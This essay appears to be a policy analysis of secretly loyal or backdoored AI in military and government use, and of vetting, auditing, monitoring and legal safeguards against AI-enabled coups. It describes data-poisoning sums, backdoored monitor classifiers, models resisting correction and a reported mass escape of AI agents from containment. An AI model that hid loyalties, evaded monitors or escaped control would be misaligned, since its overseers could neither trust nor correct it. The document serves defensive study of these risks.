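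Comparing models is difficult because those without hidden loyalties often disagree too. Suppose two such models differ in some important way on 5% of 10,000 intelligence reports. Analysts would have 500 differences to examine, and a hidden loyalty that affected ten other reports would account for only ten of 510. They would have to check whether the differences tended to help the same party, and keep records long enough to find a pattern. This is probably worth doing for attack warnings or target lists, but not for travel forms.

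*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes an arrangement that could support such comparisons. Suppliers would provide models as replaceable parts, and the state would own the software that chooses a model for each task, converts the answers into a common format, applies the rules and records what happened. No model's answer could trigger an important action without approval from an authorised person. The state would also decide when to install a new version and could go back to the old one. The proposal is conceptual, and Wei and Shu have not tested it.

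It also gives whoever runs the state's software a great deal of power. If one contractor builds it, that contractor can affect the results from every model. If one official controls it, he can send a question to several models and pass on only the answer he likes. At a minimum, an office that does not report to that official would need its own copy of the records.

Even if nobody compares the suppliers' answers, a ministry with several suppliers can remove a disloyal model sooner if a replacement is already running on the same network. Michael said that getting a model onto classified systems takes a lot of work, and Kahn told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon can take "months and months and months". Staff also need time to learn what mistakes a new model tends to make. The Pentagon was slow to remove Claude partly because it had no substitute ready.

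### A limit of half the forces

One proposal goes further and would cap how much of the military any one AI can control. The armed forces would use several AIs, including at least one with openly available weights and one that the military developed itself, and none would control close to half of the forces. The models do not command forces today, so the proposal is meant for a future in which they might.

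The cap would stop one disloyal model from taking over everything at once. But a limit of half is crude, because some units matter more than others. In Iraq, a few brigades near the capital mattered more than many divisions on the border, and an AI that controlled communications or the president's guard could be dangerous even with a small share of the troops. The military's own model would not depend on a private company, but the officials in charge of it could make it secretly loyal to themselves.

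Critics of using several suppliers object that some protect their models less well than others, so an attacker would go after the weakest. The damage would depend on whether that supplier's model could reach the others' systems. If it could not, the attacker would get only the part of the forces that used that model, whereas breaking into a sole supplier would give them all of the forces. If all the models shared a network and could change one another's files or instructions, an attacker could reach the whole military through the weakest supplier.

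The other objection is that the most capable model might persuade the rest to join it. AI agents can organise themselves against their operators' wishes. In July 2026, hundreds of them collaborated to escape containment at OpenAI, according to *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* (Croxton, 2026). Those agents belonged to one company, so the incident is weaker evidence about models from competing suppliers, but it is still a good reason not to assume that separate models will act independently just because nobody told them to cooperate.

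A state could reduce this danger by restricting communication between the models. Each model could answer without seeing what the others had written, and simple software could compare the answers. But models that plan or fight together have to exchange information, and a message about fuel or targets could also carry an attempt at persuasion. The military therefore can't rely as much on models to check one another when they work closely together.

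### States whose suppliers are all foreign

Unlike most states, the United States can at least choose among companies that are subject to its own courts and investigators. Gupta describes the position of "middle powers", countries that have serious military ambitions but lack the means to build all the AI technology they need.

A country that buys AI from several foreign suppliers is still vulnerable to their home government if they share one. If a ministry in Seoul buys from three American companies, it is protected against the failure of one of them, but Washington could put pressure on all three. Using both American and Chinese suppliers would keep any one government from having influence over them all, but China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese companies to cooperate with its security services. The ministry would then have to expose sensitive work to products from companies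 subject to two foreign powers, and each power would have a reason to exploit what it learned.

Countries had this problem before AI. France sold India Rafale fighter jets but kept the source code for the radar, mission computer and electronic warfare equipment, so India needs French permission for any major modification. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to attack Russian ships in Crimea, because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his company's Starlink service there. Ukraine could see that its drones had stopped, but Gupta is more worried about a supplier that slows a model down, makes it slightly less accurate or substitutes an older version, any of which could look like a technical fault.

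A hidden loyalty would be even harder to notice, and the supplier could put it only in the version it exports. Crypto AG did this with cipher machines for decades. A government could compare the fingerprint of its copy's weights with that of the copy sold to the supplier's own government, but it would need both files. The fingerprints would differ anyway, because governments buy specially tuned versions.

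Building a model at home removes only part of a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. South Korea has committed $75 billion to domestic AI, but its national model project runs on Nvidia chips. India's government has deployed more than 38,000 AI chips, all of them foreign, and Gupta reports that 90% of the country's AI computing takes place on American servers. Foreign chip-makers can delay deliveries and foreign cloud companies can cut off access, but neither could easily plant a loyalty in a model the country trained itself. Domestic training is therefore more useful against hidden loyalties than against losing access to chips or servers.

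Open weights are a cheaper compromise. Once a ministry has downloaded a model and runs it on its own computers, the supplier can't withdraw it or secretly make it worse. But the downloaded model could contain a hidden loyalty, just as DeepSeek's published weights contained a political slant.

Gupta wants contracts to bar suppliers from withdrawing service during a conflict and to require them to disclose important changes in a model's capability or accuracy. These terms would help against an unreliable company, but much less if the company's own government had ordered the change, because the customer would probably have to seek a remedy in that government's courts. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in American courts, but a foreign army that depends on an American model has no comparable standing.

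Two countries at war might even depend on the same supplier. No treaty requires an AI company to stay neutral or to warn a customer before it stops a service. If that company's model secretly favoured one side, the other side could not find out by asking the supplier. It would need a second model, even a less capable one, from a supplier based in another country, and people with enough time to compare the two models' answers.

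## Proposals for vetting AI before and during government use

Buying from several suppliers limits the damage one disloyal model can do, but a ministry still has to decide which models to adopt and how far to trust them afterwards. Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 address these decisions. They recommend many of the same techniques and differ mainly in who they treat as the likely culprit.

### Four proposals and the culprits they have in mind

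Davidson and colleagues worry most about the leaders of AI companies and governments. They would start with written rules requiring AI systems to obey the law, refuse to help anyone evade a developer's security or plant a loyalty, and never serve a party's interests. Developers would write these rules into a model spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave and guides its training. The rules would also go into government contracts, which officials cannot change on their own. To enforce the rules, they would use audits and security strong enough to stop the company's own executives. Under their proposals, no single person could direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

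In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues put less faith in rules, because the regulators and customers who would enforce them would not know about an undisclosed loyalty. They therefore concentrate on technical defences. Developers would not trust anyone with the training systems because of rank alone, including the chief executive. Governments would get their testing tools from someone other than the company whose model they were testing.

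Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers, so they rely heavily on government experts. They want the government to stage mock attacks on AI companies, write voluntary security standards, set up a centre where developers and intelligence agencies can warn each other, and pay for research. They also discuss disloyal executives, who can override security controls, and mention the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron. But executive agencies would run all four programmes, which leaves a disloyal official in a strong position.

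*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) is about models that acquire bad goals by accident. It proposes that agencies treat a model on a classified network much as they treat an employee with a security clearance. US policy defines an insider threat as someone with authorised access who might harm national security, whether or not they mean to. Most existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover AI. Under the proposal, agencies would test each model in the conditions of its job, monitor it continuously, and withdraw its access if it did anything on a list of disqualifying acts. This would also help against planted loyalties, since monitoring can catch a model leaking a file whatever the reason for the leak.

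Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the risks from models and people "functionally indistinguishable". Investigators can look into an employee's debts, foreign contacts and previous jobs. A model has none of these, and the closest substitute is its training record, which the supplier holds. Vetting doesn't always work on people either. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, hid for decades that he was giving counterintelligence secrets to a hostile state.

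### One purchase, from training to retirement

Imagine that the defence ministry of a democracy buys a model to summarise intelligence and write software. Three people want it to serve them instead. A foreign intelligence officer is planting documents on the public internet. The developer's chief executive wants influence over the ministry. An aide to the defence minister wants the model to favour the minister over rivals in the cabinet. The ministry could use these checks:

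| Stage | Check and who performs it | Access it needs | What it could catch | What would slip through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer divides and logs the work, and outside auditors read the logs | Training data, code, histories of changes, staff's requests to AI assistants | Crude poisoned documents, or an order from the chief executive | Training data that looks harmless |
| Acceptance | Independent auditors test for loyalty to named people, and red teams test the auditors | The weights and all the training records | A loyalty to someone on the auditors' list | An unlisted beneficiary or a very narrow activation condition |
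| Installation | Two separate offices approve the model and its standing instructions | Fingerprints and the full text of the instructions | The aide's secret instruction | A loyalty already in the weights |
| Daily use | A monitor from another supplier checks the work, and reviewers study the logs | Requests, answers, visible reasoning and actions | Leaks, sabotage or repeated favours | A rare change of emphasis |
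| Updates | The auditors repeat their tests | Both versions and the new training records | A loyalty added since the purchase | A loyalty that both versions share |
| Retirement | The ministry withdraws the model's permissions, and an outside archive keeps a copy | Weights, instructions and logs | A loyalty that new evidence brings to light | Harm the model has already done |

**Training.** The foreign officer has no access to the company and has to rely on volume. If 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor and the developer's filter removes 99.9% of such documents, the officer has to plant 250,000. This sounds like a lot, but Banerjee and Aarne calculate how little it is beside the whole training set. At about 1,150 tokens per document (a token is a word or part of one), the officer needs

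250,000 × 1,150 ≈ 288 million tokens

That is about 0.0003% of the 100 trillion tokens a very large model might learn from. Real filters also remove harmless text, so a stricter filter may make the model worse.

To check that nobody has weakened the filter, the developer can add known malicious samples to the data and see whether the filter removes them. Filters do worse against subtle methods that an insider could use in later training. In one such attack, Phantom Transfer, an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned samples even after researchers gave it an exact description of the attack.

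An AI company's chief executive who wanted to plant a secret loyalty in a model would probably ask the company's automated researchers to do it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay comparing planted loyalties with accidental ones, argues that defenders can therefore concentrate on what people write to those systems. The request has to be clear enough for the AI to act on, so it should be easier to recognise than whatever the AI does next. But this works only if the chief executive cannot delete the logs of these messages or decide who reads them. The developer would have to copy each message to an outside auditor as it was written.

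Auditors should look hardest at the records of the final stages of training. If the executive plants a loyalty in the ninth month of a year's training, the last three months may remove it, unless the executive also teaches the model to resist correction. A loyalty planted at the end has no later training to remove it. Davidson and colleagues would also split the work among three teams, with one writing the model spec, another turning it into training data and a third training the model, so that a plotter in one team could not control the whole process.

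Banerjee and Aarne propose security standards with three levels. The lowest protects against criminals and insiders with about ten people and up to $1 million. The highest protects against a state that assigns 1,000 people and close to $1 billion to an attack. A supplier of military AI needs the highest level, but the technology for it isn't ready.

**Acceptance.** Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see the weights, the training data, the code that produced both, the history of changes to that code, and any other useful logs. Auditors can then look for tampering as well as question the model. This matters because *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found questioning alone unreliable.

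The essay on secretly loyal AIs estimates that about 25 people, mostly senior officials and AI executives, are likely enough to benefit from a secret loyalty to be worth testing for. With so few names, auditors could test for loyalty to each person in many situations. Adding every technical insider at the leading companies could bring the list to 2,000 names. A computer could still run the tests, but the auditors would have far more false leads to follow up.

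The ministry also needs to know how good its auditors are. Banerjee and Aarne propose a test modelled on Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team simulated attacks on American military networks and infrastructure using only publicly available tools. The defences did badly, and the results led to the creation of what became US Cyber Command. In the AI version, intelligence staff would try to break into a developer's systems, and private security firms would try to corrupt models on separate test equipment. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year the government could require large federal contractors to take part.

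Such an exercise would give the ministry a number to work with. Suppose that red teams plant loyalties in 20 models and the auditors find 12, or 60%. Suppose also that the ministry thought there was a 5% chance that its supplier's model was disloyal, and that the auditors never accuse a clean model. If the model passes the audit, the chance that it is disloyal falls to

(0.05 × 0.4) ÷ (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) ≈ 2%

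This is a real improvement, but it does not establish that a system is free of hidden loyalties. A patient attacker would probably hide a loyalty better than a red team working to a deadline.

**Installation.** The aide gets a contractor to add a line to the model's standing instructions telling it to present the minister's proposals first and most favourably. Requiring two people to approve every change helps only if at least one of them doesn't work for the minister. Banerjee and Aarne also propose giving users a way to confirm which model and instructions they are using, so an analyst in another department might notice the line. If the aide arranged extra training on the ministry's own files instead, the bias would be in the model's weights, and the auditors would have to audit the model again from the start.

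**Daily use.** The ministry should assume that its earlier checks missed something. Banerjee and Aarne recommend AI control, a set of methods for getting useful work from a model that may be disloyal. The ministry would give the model only the files a task requires, run it in an isolated environment, and have another system check its work before anyone acted on it.

The monitor could be disloyal too. Bowers and colleagues (2026) needed only 32 poisoned training examples to plant a backdoor in a classifier of the kind used as a monitor, and the damage was too slight to be found by the usual attempts to break the classifier. This is a good reason to follow Kwon and colleagues' advice to get the monitor from a different source than the model it monitors. Reviewing logs afterwards works best if a plotter needs many bad answers to succeed, but Davidson and colleagues point out that one may be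 enough in a military system.

They also want AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Pistillo and colleagues classify whistleblowing by a model as a security risk, because the model could leak secrets. Both are right, and the ministry could address both concerns by designating in advance a cleared office outside the minister's control as the only place the model may report to.

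More is at stake if the ministry later lets the model direct drones. Davidson and colleagues suggest two ways to keep one person from controlling too many. Junior officers could each command a small group of drones, so that a general would have to go through them, as generals do now. Or a large group could act together only after several senior people had approved the order, possibly with a court able to veto it. They also propose an off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation.

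**Updates and retirement.** An update gives the developer's staff access to the model again, so the ministry should treat it as a new purchase. When the ministry retires a model, it should keep the weights and logs. If investigators learn two years later that the developer's chief executive tampered with the training, they will need these records to work out which of the model's reports to distrust. They will also need to find the software the model wrote, which may still be running. The ministry should be wary of training the next model on the old one's answers, because that could pass on a hidden loyalty.

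According to the essay on secretly loyal AIs, a company that catches an employee who planted a loyalty can dismiss and prosecute them, then train the AI again with more confidence. The essay acknowledges that this works less well against a foreign intelligence service, which can send somebody else.

### What the model should be loyal to

Even if a model has no hidden loyalties, the ministry must still decide whose orders it should follow. Leading developers have published partial answers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes the rule Anthropic adopted in January 2026, under which Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. The article compares this to conscientious objection, and Anthropic compares it to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

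OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company not to let people use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published principles that also opposed concentrating power in a few companies, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). But OpenAI is wary of letting models judge which instructions they should obey. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that this would make the company an arbiter of morality.

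These commitments may not apply to a defence ministry's version. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers the company's general-access models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. OpenAI's promise never to deliberately make a model less objective through standing instructions covers products it runs itself, such as ChatGPT. In *The Code Is Not the Law*, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) object that calling such a document a constitution obscures who has power over the model and who is accountable for it. Their objection is reasonable, because a company that writes the rules, interprets them and trains the model is less constrained than a government that somebody else can overrule under a real constitution.

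Davidson and colleagues propose that AI follow the law instead. Legislatures make law in public and courts interpret it, so no company would have to define legitimacy. This would still leave gaps, because planting a hidden loyalty may not itself be illegal and would need a separate rule.

A constitutional crisis is a hard test for both ideas. Suppose a president loses an election and alleges fraud, but the electoral commission certifies the challenger as the winner. The president declares an emergency and orders the military's AI systems to take over the counting centres and cut off the commission's communications. The constitutional court rules four to three that the emergency is unlawful. The president replies that the court has no authority over national security, and parliament is split.

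A model with Anthropic's rule would probably refuse, because the order looks like an illegitimate attempt to keep power. But it would have to judge whether the fraud was real, perhaps using files the president's staff had selected. If it judged wrongly, a private company's training choices would have helped decide who governs.

A law-following model would have to work out what the law requires while the authorities disagree. Davidson and colleagues consider three methods and find a danger in each:

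- The model could follow what the authors of its rules intended. But those authors could have intentions that nobody else knew about.
- The model could defer to a court or committee. But judges who knew that the army's machines would obey any ruling could seize power themselves.
- The model could rely on its own reading of the text. But a clever lawyer might find a loophole that nobody meant to leave.

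In the AXRP podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests a compromise in which AI follows the ruling it predicts the Supreme Court would make if the judges acted in good faith. This would protect against a court full of the president's friends. In the example, however, the model might predict that honest judges would have sided with the president, and it would then follow that prediction instead of the court's actual ruling.

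The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raises the deeper objection that a country can obey its laws too strictly. The United States, for example, began by breaking away from Britain illegally. Filan is also only 90% sure that the US Air Force is constitutional, since the Constitution mentions only an army and a navy. Davidson concedes that even a careful version of law-following might prevent too much change, and says that automating an army means deciding in advance whom it will support in a crisis like the break from Britain.

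Telling the models to do nothing in a crisis could also help a plotter. Davidson thinks a plotter might succeed with only 10% of the military's AI systems if the other 90% did nothing. This fits Singh's account of coups, in which a small force wins because nobody visibly resists.

Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest that AI weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with an uprising. This narrow rule may be the safest for now. In the example, the AI would keep watching the borders, refuse both of the president's orders and report them to the court and parliament. The president would then have to persuade soldiers to carry out the orders, and they might refuse. The possibility of refusal is one of the oldest obstacles to a coup, but the rule preserves it only as long as the country has enough human soldiers to make a difference.

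A disloyal model could recite any of these rules perfectly and still break them later. But a clear rule gives auditors something to test. They could run the same crisis scenario twice, swapping the two candidates' names the second time, and a model that followed the law should give the same answer both times.

### Who checks the checkers

The imagined ministry's security office has good reasons to check for loyalty to a foreign state or the supplier, but much less reason to check for loyalty to its own minister. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* makes this argument about the United States. It says that every institution now able to evaluate frontier models for the government is in the executive branch. That branch also awards AI contracts, licenses chip exports, enforces antitrust law and decides which products are secure enough to buy.

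Companies that depend on a regulator learn to guess what it wants, so an official might never have to ask for a biased model. The commentary also describes how Biden administration officials pressed social media companies to remove posts during the pandemic. Two courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. Testing can become a means of pressure too, since officials who examine a model's answers can let the company know which ones they dislike.

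The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to set up an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or in a similar body. It adds that companies might welcome this, because they could truthfully tell an official that nobody could plant a loyalty without getting caught, though audits so far have not performed well enough to make that true yet. The proposal is still the best available for catching a loyalty to the president. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests some American models and doesn't answer to the president either, but it is part of a government with its own interests.

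A majority party could capture a legislative evaluator by cutting its budget or suppressing its reports, especially if the party also held the presidency. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing information with legislators from all the major parties, which would make reports harder to suppress. Legislators also need advice that doesn't come from the AI system being audited. Congressional offices mostly use the same commercial models as the public, so a busy member might well ask a suspect model to summarise an audit of that same model.

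Courts are more independent, but they can't act until someone brings a case. They also often defer to the government on security, as the D.C. Circuit did in a case involving Anthropic. Davidson describes filling the courts with loyalists as a typical step when an elected leader dismantles the limits on their own power.

Outside auditors depend on whoever pays them and gives them access. If a company refuses to show them everything, Davidson and colleagues suggest that its own staff could do the deepest audit and outsiders could do a shallower one. This is better than nothing, but the chief executive can fire the staff who see the most revealing evidence.

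Rival companies have the skills and a commercial motive to check each other's AI. In the podcast, Davidson proposes having two companies' models audit each other, and letting one company's AI control a robot while the other's can shut it down. But an official who buys from both companies could pressure them both, and the rivals might agree to overlook each other's faults. There may also be no rival good enough. According to the essay on secretly loyal AIs, one company will more likely than not pull ahead of all the others.

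Every checker depends on somebody, so the ministry should choose checkers who don't depend on the person they are checking for. Intelligence agencies can look for a backdoor planted by a foreign officer. Rival companies and auditors paid by the ministry can look for a hidden loyalty planted by the developer's chief executive. Someone the minister can neither dismiss nor promote has to look for one planted by the minister's aide. All of these checkers need the training records, and none should be able to stop the others from reporting what they find.

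### What American law requires

The United States requires few of these checks. The federal rule on political neutrality makes suppliers hand over documents but exempts national security systems. The supply chain laws let officials exclude a supplier without testing its model.

Some states regulate developers directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks and incident reports, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws could help an employee who saw an executive tampering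 with a model. But an audit of a company's safety procedures won't reveal a planted loyalty unless the auditors also look for one.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress that would go further. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, so the government could insist on something like the acceptance audit. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It comes closest of the three to checking the training stage, provided the evaluators could see the training records.

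All three would restrain companies more than they would restrain officials, because the Commerce Department is part of the executive branch. A company that needs the regulator's approval for every advanced model would have one more reason to please the president. Congress could reduce this danger by giving its own evaluator the same access.

### Doubts about the threat

Many people who take AI risks seriously doubt that AI will help anyone seize a country. Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that armed forces are too large, too physical and too slow to change. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. AI agents that controlled the internet and the power grid could still have disabled almost none of it. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Pentagon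 used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. AI would have to overcome many such obstacles one after another, so Steckler considers the worst outcomes improbable and wants safety advocates to concentrate on poorly controlled military AI.

Steckler's argument is about AI that rebels against everyone, and it is weaker when applied to a person plotting a coup with AI's help. A general or a president already has lawful authority over troops, so he or she doesn't need AI to capture every helicopter. A disloyal model could help by hiding a warning, or by advising hundreds of officers at once that resistance is hopeless. Desk software also spreads much faster than aircraft, as GenAI.mil's growth shows. But Steckler's point about equipment does count against a coup by robots in the near future, because the robot army it would require does not yet exist.

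Nobody can reliably estimate how likely an AI-enabled coup is. Davidson puts the chance at 10% for the United States, a figure he calls "very made up". He explained it roughly as two unlikely steps with a 40% chance each, which gives 16% rather than 10%, and then added that there are two routes, through a company or through the government. If the routes were independent, the total would be about 29%. If each step had a 20% chance instead, it would be about 8%. Estimates that change this much with their assumptions cannot justify an expensive programme by themselves.

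Some precautions against coups might make other dangers worse. A participant in an online discussion of Davidson and colleagues' report thought that government-imposed audits would reduce the risk of AI itself taking over, but that other measures could increase it. The clearest conflict is over the number of AI projects. A single, heavily guarded project might reduce the pressure to cut corners, but it would also give a plotter a single target and leave no rival project able to check it.

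Most of the checks in the imagined purchase would be worth having even if Steckler is right. Logs, limited permissions and independent monitors also guard against ordinary errors, foreign hacking and models that misbehave for no one's benefit. Limits on how many weapons one person's AI can direct matter less while AI directs few weapons, and a government could agree on them now and apply them later. Training records are more urgent because a developer that doesn't keep them while training a model cannot recreate them afterwards, and a ministry may still be using that model, or software the model wrote, when it first has a reason to ask for them.
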